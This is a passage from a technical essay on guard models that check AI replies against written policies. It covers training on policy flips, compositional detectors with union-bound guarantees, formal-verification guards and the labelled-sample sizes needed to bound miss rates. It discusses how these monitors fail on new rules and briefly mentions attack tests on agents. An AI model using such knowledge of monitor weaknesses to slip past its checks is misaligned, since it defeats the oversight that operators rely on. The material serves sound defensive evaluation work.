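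Some newer work no longer relies on plain invariance. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) addresses domains that differ in both distributions, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) proposes reweighting instead.

New rules are a harder test than most of these benchmarks because a new rule can change the correct verdict on the same reply. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the domain probably doesn't affect the correct label in any of their datasets except Colored MNIST. For example, the correct label for a dog is "dog" in both a photo and a sketch.

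### Features that hide the rule

Suppose the bank applies DANN to a rule-reading checker and treats each rule as a domain. The domain classifier is then trained to identify the rule from the features, and the extractor is trained to prevent this. If training succeeds, the features have the same distribution under every rule, so the checker must flag the same share of replies under the old ban as under the wider one. Out of every 100 replies, 8 more are violations under the wider ban, so the checker's error rates under the two bans add up to at least 8%. An individual reply can still have different features under each ban. But if the replies are the same under both, the extractor can align the features perfectly by ignoring the text of the rule, and no other way of aligning them perfectly allows a lower total error. The rule-reading checker would then become a fixed-rule checker, which gets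 one case wrong in every policy flip.

IRM fails for a different reason if the features describe only the reply. Suppose the bank trains on both versions of the ban, with the same replies under each. The newly banned replies were compliant under the old ban and nothing else has changed, so any feature value they have must have a higher violation rate under the wider ban. No features of the reply alone can therefore meet IRM's condition. Even a constant feature fails, because 10% of replies violate the old ban and 18% violate the wider one.

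IRM's condition is reasonable for features of both the rule and the reply. The ideal feature would be "this reply breaks this rule", which indicates a violation with certainty under any rule. DANN would penalise even this feature, because it is true of 10% of pairs under one rule and 18% under the other, and that difference helps the domain classifier tell the rules apart. The feature meets IRM's condition, but meeting that condition on the old rules doesn't prove that a checker has found this feature or can compute it from an unfamiliar text.

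### Invariance to wording, order and format

The best argument for invariance is that many differences between rule texts are irrelevant. When the bank's lawyers reword a rule without changing its meaning, every verdict should stay the same. Verdicts should usually also stay the same when they reorder independent clauses or turn a paragraph into a list. A checker that changes its verdicts in these cases makes unnecessary errors.

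This kind of invariance can preserve a guarantee. If a checker gives every reply an identical score under both wordings, and the correct verdicts and the mix of replies stay the same, the old threshold has the same miss rate. The bank can compare the scores on its old replies, and it needs no new labels, only a lawyer's assurance that the two texts mean the same thing.

Developers can try to make features look the same across rules with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples and keeps their labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as "feature removal", because the model learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Removing features helps if they were misleading but does harm if they mattered. For example, Vuong and colleagues note that changing the colours in a photograph is harmless for most objects but not for a traffic light.

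Details of a rule or reply that seem superficial can change the correct verdict, just as color matters for a traffic light. The order of clauses matters if the policy says that the first applicable clause wins. Formatting matters if a company forbids emojis or requires a warning in bold. As the bank's wider ban shows, deleting a single word from a rule can change many verdicts. Before using an alteration in training, a developer therefore has to check that it leaves the correct verdict unchanged for every combination of rule and reply, not just for the subject of the rule. When an alteration does change the verdict, the checker needs to learn that the difference matters. Training on paired policies can teach this by showing the checker the same reply with a different label under each policy.

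## Which changes in training help checkers with new rules?

Suppose the bank trains a rule-reading checker only on its old ban on recommending named products. Every training example then contains the same rule text, so the text doesn't help the checker tell which replies to flag. A checker that ignores the text does as well in training as one that uses it. The bank's checker learns to recognise risky replies, and its verdicts barely change when the rule changes.

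Showing a checker the same reply under two rules that give opposite verdicts helps, because a checker that ignores the rules' text must get one verdict wrong. The rule texts also have to vary too much for the checker to memorise which verdict goes with each. Adding a second rule on another subject may not help, because the checker can often tell from the reply alone which rule applies.

### Editing the policy in the training data

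Liu and colleagues call their method Augmented Policy Training. They began with 24,096 prompts labelled under a familiar policy with 12 numbered categories. They kept each original and added one copy with an altered policy, which they produced in one of two ways:

1. **Deleting categories.** They removed between one and five categories at random and renumbered the rest. If the prompt was a violation, they kept at least one category that it violated, so the verdict stayed the same but the category's number could change. A question about injecting drugs, for example, violates category 5 of the original policy and category 3 once two earlier categories are gone.
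2. **Editing guidelines.** For compliant prompts, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a category or add a new one so that the prompt became a violation. Asking whether humans may eat any animal complies with the original policy but violates one with a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. If Claude judged a prompt too harmless for this, they deleted categories instead.

The table shows results on the unfamiliar financial policy. "Untrained" means the general model before any training on safety cases.

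| Model and training | Precision | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untrained | 0.38 | 2% | 0.54 |
| Llama 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.99 | 45% | 0.71 |
| Llama 1B, same data duplicated | 0.99 | 49% | 0.67 |
| Llama 1B, categories shuffled | 0.99 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Llama 1B, deletion only | 0.98 | 36% | 0.77 |
| Llama 1B, editing only | 0.50 | 0% | 0.67 |
| Llama 1B, deletion and editing | 0.90 | 22% | 0.83 |
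| Gemma 2B, untrained | 0.93 | 28% | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 39% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2B, deletion and editing | 0.80 | 19% | 0.80 |

For Llama, the full method clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning, and the results with duplicated data rule out the larger training set as the reason. Shuffling the categories, which only teaches the checker to ignore their order, helps much less. For Gemma, the method mostly reverses the harm from fine-tuning. F1 returns to about the untrained model's level, with fewer misses but more false alarms.

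Ordinary fine-tuning hurt performance even more when the checker also had to name the category. On the financial policy, F1 for this task fell from 0.19 to 0.02 for Llama and 0.01 for Gemma. This may well be because the models memorised the category numbers used in training. Category 7, for example, is sexual content involving minors in the training policy but personal information in the financial one. With the full method, F1 rose to 0.39 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma.

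Editing alone probably taught Llama to flag more often whenever a policy looked unfamiliar, because every edited policy in the training data came with a violation. Deletion weakens this shortcut by adding altered policies with compliant prompts, but 83% of all the altered copies are still violations. Some of the drop in the miss rate may therefore come from flagging more readily, which an operator could also achieve by lowering the threshold. The published figures don't include the scores needed to tell how much.

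Liu and colleagues only turned compliant cases into violations, never the reverse, because a prompt may violate several categories and an automatic edit could easily miss one. The training therefore resembles the bank's wider ban more than a new exception that allows something previously forbidden.

Liu and colleagues didn't train on the financial policy, but they used 800 labelled financial cases for validation while developing their models. So the results on the remaining 2,333 cases may be somewhat better than an operator would get on a policy with no labelled cases.

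### Training on policy flips

Song and colleagues trained their image checkers in two stages. The first stage used 3,000 examples under 16 policies, and in 2,000 of those examples the verdict depended on which policy applied. The researchers shuffled the seven policies in each example and changed their identifiers so the checkers couldn't rely on a policy's position or name.

The second stage used 1,908 pairs of examples. Each pair has the same image under two policies, one that permits it and one that blocks it. Song and colleagues wrote 14 extra policies for this stage. For instance, their dating app policy permits a photograph of someone in swimwear, but their museum archive policy does not.

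Ordinary training treats the two examples separately. The second stage adds a pair loss that compares them:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)])

Here s is the checker's violation score for the image, and m is the margin by which the score should be higher under the blocking policy. With a margin of 1, a score of 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.5 under the other gives a loss of 0.5, while scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give a loss of zero. A checker that ignores the policy gives both examples the same score, so its loss is always m.

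The pair loss controls only the gap between the two scores. If the threshold is 2, scores of 5 and 3 satisfy the margin but the checker still flags both examples. Song and colleagues therefore combine the pair loss with terms that train the checker to give the correct verdict on each example and to name the violated category.

The next table gives F1 averaged over the familiar and held-out policies.

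| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.610 | 0.206 |
| First stage without randomised policies | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| First stage with randomised policies | 0.658 | 0.729 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 0.667 | 0.769 |

Removing the pair loss lowers the 7B model's F1 from 0.769 to 0.592. Song and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from comparing the paired examples and not just from more data. But this drop overstates what the second stage adds, because training on the pairs without the pair loss left both models worse than after the first stage. The complete method raises F1 over the first stage by 0.04 for the 7B model and 0.01 for the 3B model. It isn't clear why ordinary training on the pairs does so much harm.

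In the first stage, randomisation improved the 7B model's average F1 but lowered its paired score on the held-out policies. The paired score counts a policy flip only if both verdicts are right. The untrained 7B model scored 0%, and the first stage raised this to 67% without randomisation and 58% with it. The second stage brought the score to 70%, so most of the gain on new policies came from ordinary fine-tuning on many policies with conflicting verdicts. For the 3B model, the second stage lowered the held-out paired score from 52% to 51%.

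The 7B model also improved on policies that other researchers wrote. It scored 0.617 on SafeEditBench, the test with five policies of increasing strictness, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model. This is better evidence of transfer than a gain on policies from the same catalogue.

A checker can learn from policy pairs only the kinds of flip that the pairs contain. The second stage included 834 privacy examples, but its two extra privacy policies, for property listings and product reviews, both block identity documents. This stage therefore didn't prepare the checker for the reversed privacy policy, and the checker failed on it.

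### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Piao and colleagues use it in the second stage of a method called SafeGuard-VL. In the first stage, the model learns to describe harmful images in detail without judging them. To produce the training descriptions, the original model captions about 100,000 images, and a more permissive model adds the harmful details missing from the captions. In the second stage, the model sees an image and a policy, generates several answers, and earns a reward for each answer whose verdict matches the image's label under that policy.

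Piao and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to preserve more of the model's general abilities because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives. Their experiments with one policy at a time partly support this. Fine-tuning on the most permissive policy had made the checker ignore the policy text, whereas reinforcement learning changed the scores under the other four policies very little. But the model also learned much less, and its accuracy on the permissive policy rose only from 47% to 50%. When they trained on the strictest policy instead, fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning on three of the other four policies.

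They also compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same multi-policy training data, without the caption stage. Across the five policies in SafeEditBench, the untrained model scored 0.487, the fine-tuned model 0.328, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 0.456. Both methods therefore lowered the score, though reinforcement learning lowered it less. Adding edited images that differed only in the harmful detail raised the score to 0.494. With 124 test images, a difference of 0.007 from the untrained model is too small to count as an improvement.

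The method was much better at teaching the model to recognise harmful content. On UnsafeBench, which tests a single conventional policy, F1 rose from 0.417 to 0.624 with reinforcement learning alone and to 0.722 with both stages. On Song and colleagues' policy flips, the version without captions had a higher average F1 than the untrained model (0.51 against 0.21), but its paired score was no better (4% against 5%).

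A reward that depends on the policy may not be enough. If few training images get different verdicts under different policies, a model can earn most of the reward by judging the image and ignoring the policy.

### Varying the format

*UniGuard* varies the format of each case instead of the policy. It trains on 1,000 safety cases rewritten as prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions, among other formats. A contrastive loss pulls together the internal features of versions of the same case that share a label, and pushes other examples apart. Unlike the methods that make features look the same across rules, *UniGuard* aligns only examples with the same label.

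The training data contained no written policies, but results on policy tests improved. F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.75 on DynaBench, the test of company rules, and from 0.04 to 0.65 on PolicyGuardBench, the test of web agents. Much of the apparent gain on PolicyGuardBench could come from flagging more cases, because the original model passed nearly everything and a checker that flags everything scores about 0.60.

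A further experiment added policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set to the training data. F1 rose from 0.648 to 0.703 on that benchmark, but only from 0.749 to 0.753 on DynaBench and from 0.664 to 0.665 on a test of agent safety without custom policies. Training on policies helped most with new policies of the same kind. A bank that trains its checker on product rules should likewise expect more benefit for its next product rule than for its first privacy rule.

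### Reasoning before the verdict

Evidence conflicts on whether writing out its reasoning helps a checker connect the policy to the case. Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same examples with and without a short written explanation before the verdict. Average F1 was lower with the explanation, at 0.615 against 0.658 for the 3B model and 0.640 against 0.729 for the 7B model. On held-out policies alone, the 3B model's accuracy was slightly higher with the explanation (61.5% against 60.7%), but its paired score was lower (42% against 52%).

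The gap was larger after the second stage, but that comparison is less informative because the training method also differed. The models with reasoning were trained with reinforcement learning, while the models without reasoning were trained with the pair loss.

Reasoning raised the average paired scores of two general Qwen3.5 models that had no training on these policies. The larger model's score rose from 19% to 30%, and its F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.52. The smaller model's score rose from 4% to 18%, but its F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.32. With reasoning, the larger model took about 13 seconds per image instead of 0.12, which is too slow for many live checks.

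The results may conflict because the fine-tuned models learned from explanations written by a model that already knew the correct verdict. Copying these may teach a checker to produce plausible explanations without teaching it to reach the verdict from the policy. The general models used their own reasoning. The experiments don't test this possibility directly, and they cover only images.

Reasoning can also make calibration harder, as with the earlier checker whose scores were almost all zero or one. A bank that wants a checker that reasons should check that its scores still separate uncertain cases from clear ones.

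### From lower average error to a guarantee

Better training can greatly reduce the gap in miss rates between familiar and new rules. After ordinary fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' Gemma model had a miss rate 28 percentage points higher under the financial policy than under the familiar one. Their method reduced this gap to 5 points. But on Do-Not-Answer, a dataset that mixes familiar and new categories, their method led to a higher miss rate than ordinary fine-tuning (43% versus 36%), which testing only the financial policy would not have revealed.

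Averages can also hide failures within a policy. After training with the full method, the Llama model missed 22% of financial violations overall but 50% of disclosures of confidential information.

None of these training methods provides a bound for the next rule. The domain adaptation bound covers every classifier the network could become, and training only changes which one the bank uses.

Tests on held-out policies give only a rough idea of how often a checker will fail. Song and colleagues' 7B model did worse than a coin toss on at least one of 12 held-out policies. Even if that was the only such failure and the policies were a random sample, the model could fail this way on up to about a third of future policies, at 95% confidence.

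Training could still reduce the false alarms that come with a guarantee. When the bank calibrates across a random sample of rules, most of the extra false alarms arise because some rules are harder than others, so a checker that performs more evenly across rules raises fewer. Average F1 doesn't measure this evenness, so the bank would have to compare the thresholds that different rules need for the same miss rate.

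The bank also has to keep the calibration rules out of training. If it has 40 suitable rules and wants 95% confidence, it needs at least 19 for calibration and can train on at most 21. Thousands of policies edited by a language model can't replace the calibration rules, unless the bank's next rule is equally likely to come from the same process.

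## Does a guarantee carry over when a new rule is built from old parts?

If a checker goes from reply to verdict in one step, its error rate applies to only one rule. The bank could use two steps instead. Separate detectors first establish facts about a case, such as whether the reply gives investment advice, and a written formula then combines the facts into a verdict. The detectors don't take the rule as input, so their outputs don't change when the rule does. If a new rule depends on the same facts, the bank only has to write a new formula.

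Suppose the bank has three detectors and knows how often each one is wrong:

| Detector's question | Share of cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the reply give investment advice? | 1% |
| Is the customer a minor? | 2% |
| Does the reply include a risk warning? | 2% |

The old rule forbids investment advice without a risk warning. The new rule also forbids investment advice to minors, with or without a warning:

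old formula: flag if advice and not warning

new formula: flag if advice and (minor or not warning)

### Why the error stays below 5%

If all three detectors are right about a case, the formula works from the true facts and gives the correct verdict. The verdict can therefore be wrong only if at least one detector is wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

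new error ≤ 1% + 2% + 2% = 5%

The detectors' errors don't have to be independent, and the argument works for any formula. Three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible formulas, and every error that any of them can make falls within the same 5% of cases. Even someone who knew all the detectors' mistakes and chose the worst formula could not push the error above 5%. Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility proofs don't apply, because in those proofs the correct verdicts can vary freely, whereas here the facts determine them.

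The bank can often get a tighter bound on the error than the sum of the three rates. If reviewers label all three facts for the same 1,000 cases and find 35 cases where at least one detector is wrong, the error under any formula is at most 3.5%, give or take sampling error.

The reversed privacy policy that Song and colleagues' image checkers failed on shows why this design is attractive. The policy blocks every image that contains neither an identity document nor a bank card. If a separate detector for these items were right about 98% of images, the verdicts under this policy would be right for the same 98%, because the new formula only puts "not" in front of the old fact.

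The guarantee has three premises:

1. The new rule applies to the same mix of cases on which the bank measured the detectors.
2. The new rule depends only on facts that the detectors cover.
3. The formula expresses the rule correctly.

### When the new rule governs few cases

The 5% is a share of all cases. If the new rule governs only a tenth of them, all the errors could fall in that tenth. Out of every 100 cases, 5 of the 10 the rule governs would then get the wrong verdict, an error rate of 50%.

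The miss rate can be even higher. If 2% of the bank's customers are minors, a detector that always answers "adult" is wrong in only 2% of cases, but the bank would miss every violation that the new clause adds.

The bank could instead measure each detector's miss rate, the share of cases containing a fact where the detector fails to find it. Whether these rates carry over depends on how the formula joins the facts. Suppose two detectors each have a miss rate of 5%. If the new rule forbids either of two things, the checker misses at most 10% of violations, however common each thing is. If the rule forbids only the combination, that limit doesn't hold. For example, if 10 of 100 replies that give investment advice go to minors, the 5 that the advice detector misses could all be among those 10.

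When a rule has an exception, a false alarm from the detector for that exception can make the checker miss a violation. Under the old rule, for example, the checker passes a violation if the warning detector reports a risk warning that isn't there.

The bank can protect itself by measuring the detectors on the combinations that future rules are likely to target, such as advice to minors. This takes labels, but reviewers can produce them before anyone has written the rule because they only have to record facts.

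### How reliable are the facts?

Song and colleagues labelled PolicyShiftBench by having three models record the facts and a program compute the verdicts. The models answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each of 8,973 images, and all three agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 attribute decisions.

The program guarantees that each verdict follows from the recorded attributes, but whether those attributes are correct has to be measured. The 97.5% figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, since three models can make the same mistake. Many decisions were probably also easy, because most images contain no weapons, drugs or passports. Even so, the models disagreed on an average of 1.3 attributes per image.

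Small error rates also add up when a verdict depends on many attributes. Each case in the test combines seven policies. If those policies used 30 attributes in total, each wrong on 0.5% of images, up to 15% of verdicts could be wrong under the union bound.

In driving, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, placed hand-written rules between a trained driving network and the car's controls. The network already estimates where objects and traffic lights are. Five rules turn these estimates into limits on throttle, brakes and steering, and the guard replaces any command outside the limits with the nearest one inside them. For a red light at distance d, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

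v = √(2 · braking rate · d)

With 20 metres left and a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is about 12.6 metres per second, or 46 km/h. If the car is going faster, the guard brakes.

The formula follows from the physics of constant braking. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections safe by construction, but only if the network detects the hazard correctly. For red lights, the guard also relaxes the limit when the network has low confidence that the light is red, which weakens the protection when the light's color is uncertain.

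The safety gains themselves are measurements from a simulator:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with an infraction for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while the figures with it come from new runs of the same network, so some of the difference may be due to variation between runs. The result is still encouraging because the rules helped most where the scenes were new. But the same five rules applied throughout, so the experiment does not test transfer to new rules.

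### Missing facts and open terms

A new rule may need a fact that no detector covers. If the bank allows a recommendation only after the customer has passed a suitability test, none of the three detectors can check whether the customer passed. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives an example from a service that checks text against formal rules. If no variable records whether a doctor's note is fake, the service might return "valid" for a student who uses a fake note to justify a late submission.

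The meaning of a fact can also change while its name stays the same. If a regulator decides that cryptocurrency counts as an investment, the bank's old error rate for the advice detector no longer applies.

Terms such as "misleading" are harder. The bank could train a detector for misleading replies, but its labels would contain one group of reviewers' unwritten interpretation. Or it could replace the term with a list of facts, such as "promises a return" and "leaves out the fees". A reply can still mislead in a way that isn't on the list, and the formula will then be wrong even if every detector is right. This adds a term to the bound:

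new error ≤ sum of detector errors + translation error

The translation error is the share of cases in which the formula gives the wrong verdict even with the true facts. If 4% of replies mislead in unlisted ways, the bank's limit rises from 5% to 9%. The bank generally can't measure this error without verdicts under the new rule, which makes it similar to the labelling term in the domain adaptation bounds.

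### From policy text to formula

When the facts are sufficient and few, people can check the translation completely. The bank's three facts have eight combinations, so a lawyer can decide the correct verdict for each and compare it with the formula's. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, too many for a lawyer to check one by one.

Even short policies can leave the formula unclear. One of Song and colleagues' privacy policies lists printed addresses as blocked and document scans as allowed. A scanned letter with an address on it fits both descriptions. The program blocks it, but someone who read the policy text could reasonably allow it.

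Language models can write the formula, but someone still has to check it. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that control who may use which cloud resources. They found that language models explain these policies fluently but can't reason precisely about what the policies permit. Their tool computes which requests a policy allows and summarises them for a human reviewer. On the hardest part of a user study, it raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%.

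*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is one of several systems that combine automatic translation with formal proof. GPT-4o extracts logical rules from policy documents, other models and tools decide which facts are true of an agent's action, and verification software determines whether those facts break a rule. Because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, each rule has a learned weight, and the final verdict depends on the weighted combination. This makes the system more tolerant of bad translations, but the union bound no longer holds, because the weights can produce a wrong verdict even when the facts and rules are correct.

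In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for every permitted input. But if the model misreads "minor" as "under 16" in both the function and the conditions, the proof succeeds and the function lets through advice to 17-year-olds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as sound as the user's check of the conditions. At runtime, a language model also extracts the facts that the function needs.

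AWS uses language models to extract formal rules from a document and to translate each reply into logic. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the target format, SMT-LIB, a standard language for automated solvers. The solver starts its proof only after these translations. Each translation of a text comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, according to AWS's reference page for programmers, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*.

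The system in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a policy into narrow questions, which a small model answers, and Python code that combines the answers. Stronger models look for cases where the program departs from the policy and revise the program, but Mazza and Levi do not attempt a proof.

| System | What the proof covers | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the assigned facts break an extracted rule | 90% to 92% accuracy and 4.8% false alarms on its own benchmark |
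| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | Whether the code meets its formal conditions | 100% accuracy on access to hospital data, 95% to 97% on rules for web agents |
| Automated Reasoning checks (AWS) | Whether the translated reply agrees with the extracted rules | "Up to 99%" verification accuracy, according to the company |
| SCOPE (Mazza and Levi) | Nothing | 82% to 87% accuracy on three tasks |

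The 99% figure comes from the title of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). "Up to" means 99% is a best case, so the bank can't use it as a bound for its own rules.

VeriGuard's results also give little evidence that the proof itself prevents violations. In a test of attacks on agents, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard, but none succeeded against a language model that simply judged whether each action complied. Agents did complete more of their legitimate tasks with VeriGuard than with the language model. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification.

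Mazza and Levi's results are better evidence for splitting a policy into parts. The same small model was only 56% to 60% accurate on those three tasks when given the whole policy in one prompt. The programs were also more consistent on a fourth task. Over five runs, two mid-sized models running them changed 5% to 7% of their answers at least once, compared with 26% and 37% for two large reasoning models that judged the whole policy at once.

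But these parts are tuned to the current policy, so they can't simply be reused for the next rule. The search starts from human-labelled examples of that policy and rewords or splits a question whenever doing so improves the verdicts under it. Reusing a question from the bank with a guarantee would require keeping its wording unchanged and measuring how often its answers are factually wrong.

Automatic repair of the formula has a similar limitation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a feature that identifies the changes that would make a policy pass the customer's tests. For the bank, those tests would be replies with known verdicts under the new rule. A formula revised until it passes them may still misjudge other replies, so the bank would need a fresh set of judged replies to measure the remaining error.

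## How many labelled cases under the new rule restore a guarantee?

Once reviewers can judge replies under the new rule, the bank no longer has to assume anything about how that rule relates to the old ones. It can collect a random sample of violations of the new rule, run the checker on them and count the misses. If the checker catches 59 out of 59, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. For the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the checker must catch 299 out of 299.

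### The arithmetic of a fresh test

A checker with a miss rate of p catches n randomly drawn violations in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a checker that misses 5% or more of violations has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 in a test. For p = 1%, it takes 299 violations. Engineers call this calculation Wilks' formula, and *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) lists both numbers.

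If the bank allows up to m misses, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, ..., m misses:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to m

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are violations. The table gives the smallest n for which this chance is at most 5%.

| Misses allowed | Violations needed for a 5% limit | Violations needed for a 1% limit |
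|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

A good checker is more likely to pass a larger test. A checker with a true miss rate of 1% passes the 59-violation test only 55% of the time, but the 124-violation test 87% of the time. The bank has to choose the test in advance. If it starts with 59 violations and extends the test to 93 after seeing one miss, a checker that misses 5% of violations gets two chances and passes 7.5% of the time.

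This test only evaluates a threshold the bank already has. If the checker fails the test, the bank can set a new threshold by split conformal calibration, which needs 19 violations for a 5% target. But the 5% is an average over possible samples of 19 violations. With the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores, the true miss rate is above 5% whenever none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of violations. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

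To be 95% confident that the particular threshold it uses meets the guarantee, the bank needs 59 labelled violations and must set the threshold at the lowest of their scores. With 499 violations, it would use the 17th lowest score instead of the 25th.

Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticise this kind of limit in nuclear safety because repeating the procedure can easily give a stricter limit. Likewise, a second sample of 59 violations would give the bank a lower threshold half the time, possibly with many more false alarms.

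### Finding violations that the checker missed

The 59 violations must be a random sample of those that occur in use. If 1% of replies break the rule, reviewers have to read about 5,900 replies to find that many, and about 29,900 to find enough for the 1% limit. Reviewers would have far fewer replies to read if they read only the flagged ones, but they would then find only violations the checker had caught, so the measured miss rate would be zero however many it had missed.

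Stratified sampling uses the scores to decide where reviewers should look. The bank divides the replies into score bands, labels a different share of each band, and scales the counts back up. Here is an example with 100,000 replies:

| Score band | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 500 | 320 | 960 |
| Just below the threshold | 8,500 | 1,700 | 8 | 40 |
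| Low | 90,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. A simple random sample of 5,200 replies would have included only about 440 from the middle band and found about two of its violations, so stratifying makes that part of the estimate much more precise.

The problem is the low band, where finding no violations in a sample of 3,000 replies is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one violation per 1,000. That rate would add 90 misses and raise the miss rate to 12%. If the band contained only 10 violations, reviewers would have to read about 23,000 of its replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

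Stratifying therefore saves labels only if low scores are reliable, and they are not if the checker still follows the old ban.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that samples human labels in proportion to the models' remaining uncertainty and then reweights the results. Its confidence intervals are valid for large samples, but may be unreliable when the sample contains only a handful of rare misses. In the bank's example, a single violation found in the low band would count as 30 and raise the estimate from 4% to nearly 7%.

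The bank could also ask its staff to write 59 violations, perhaps in a day. Catching all of them would show only that the checker handles the kind of violation staff think of. People writing from the text of a rule will probably produce clear examples, whereas real violations may be hedged or spread over several sentences. Writers who set out to fool the checker would instead make it look worse than it is. If the 59 are variations on five ideas, they provide little more evidence than five violations would. Staff-written violations are still useful before launch, because a miss on a realistic example reveals a real weakness.

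### Using the old rules to save labels

Suppose the bank has found only 16 violations of the new rule, too few for split conformal calibration at 5%. Its old rules can help if they are exchangeable with the new one, which is the same assumption that guarantees from a population of rules require.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, learn from other tasks how to set a threshold from a few examples. For the bank, the method would work like this:

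1. On some of the old rules, train a model to predict the threshold a rule needs from the scores of 16 of its violations.
2. On other old rules, measure how far these predictions are off, and find one correction that brings the average miss rate down to 5%, counting the new rule as entirely missed.
3. Predict the new rule's threshold from its 16 violations and apply the correction.

Fisch and colleagues tested this on tasks with ten possible labels and 16 examples of each. At a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction had to return all ten labels because 16 examples are too few. Their method returned an average of 3.80 labels for images and 1.65 for a text task, which was to identify how two entities in a sentence are related. At a 90% target, 16 examples are enough for the ordinary method, so the gain was smaller. The average fell from 4.22 labels to 2.85 for images and from 1.84 to 1.39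 for text.

The guarantee holds on average and needs at least 19 old rules for a 5% target, as with Lee and colleagues' method for a population of rules. Fisch and colleagues built their test tasks by drawing groups of ten classes from a single collection, so the tasks are far more alike than a bank's rules are likely to be.

The 2026 method by Mallick and colleagues uses half of the first observations from a new group to adjust the scores to that group, and adds the other half to the calibration data. The new group has fewer observations than the others, which would break the symmetry that the proof requires. The method therefore treats the new group as if it were the size of a randomly chosen old group, and counts the observations it lacks as missed. Besides the earlier assumptions about groups, the proof requires the observations within each group to be independent.

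Mallick and colleagues tried this on the incomes of immigrants in California, with 20 local areas as old groups and a 90% coverage target. The prediction intervals were about $530,000 wide without data from the new area, $316,000 with five observations, and $175,000 with 20, which is 67% narrower than with none. Calibrating on the new area alone gave infinitely wide intervals with fewer than 20 observations and intervals about $211,000 wide with 20. These comparisons show how precise the intervals are but don't measure how many labels the method saves. In a simulation with 20 groups of 21 and a 95% target, their method still gave infinitely wide intervals with ten observations.

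For a checker, narrower intervals correspond to fewer false alarms. In the earlier bell-curve model, the average score of violations varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten violations of the new rule, the bank could estimate that rule's average with a standard error of about 0.3, so it would no longer need such a low threshold to allow for the hardest rule. Duchi and colleagues also use limited data from the new environment to resize their prediction sets, and report notable reductions in size. But the bank still has to find the ten violations, which means reading about 1,000 replies if 1% are violations.

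### Combining human and model-made labels

A stronger language model can judge 100,000 replies cheaply, but its mistakes would bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that estimates based on model predictions alone missed the true value in every application it tried. The method it introduces uses a small set of human labels to correct the bias:

estimated rate = model's rate on the large set + (human rate − model's rate) on the small set

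Suppose the model labels 0.3% of 100,000 unflagged replies as violations. Reviewers then label another 5,000, chosen at random, and find 5 violations, while the model labels 15 of the same 5,000 as violations. The correction is −10/5,000, or −0.2%, so an estimated 0.1% of unflagged replies are missed violations. This estimate requires no assumptions about the old rules and is right on average even if the model is poor, provided that both sets of replies come from the same source.

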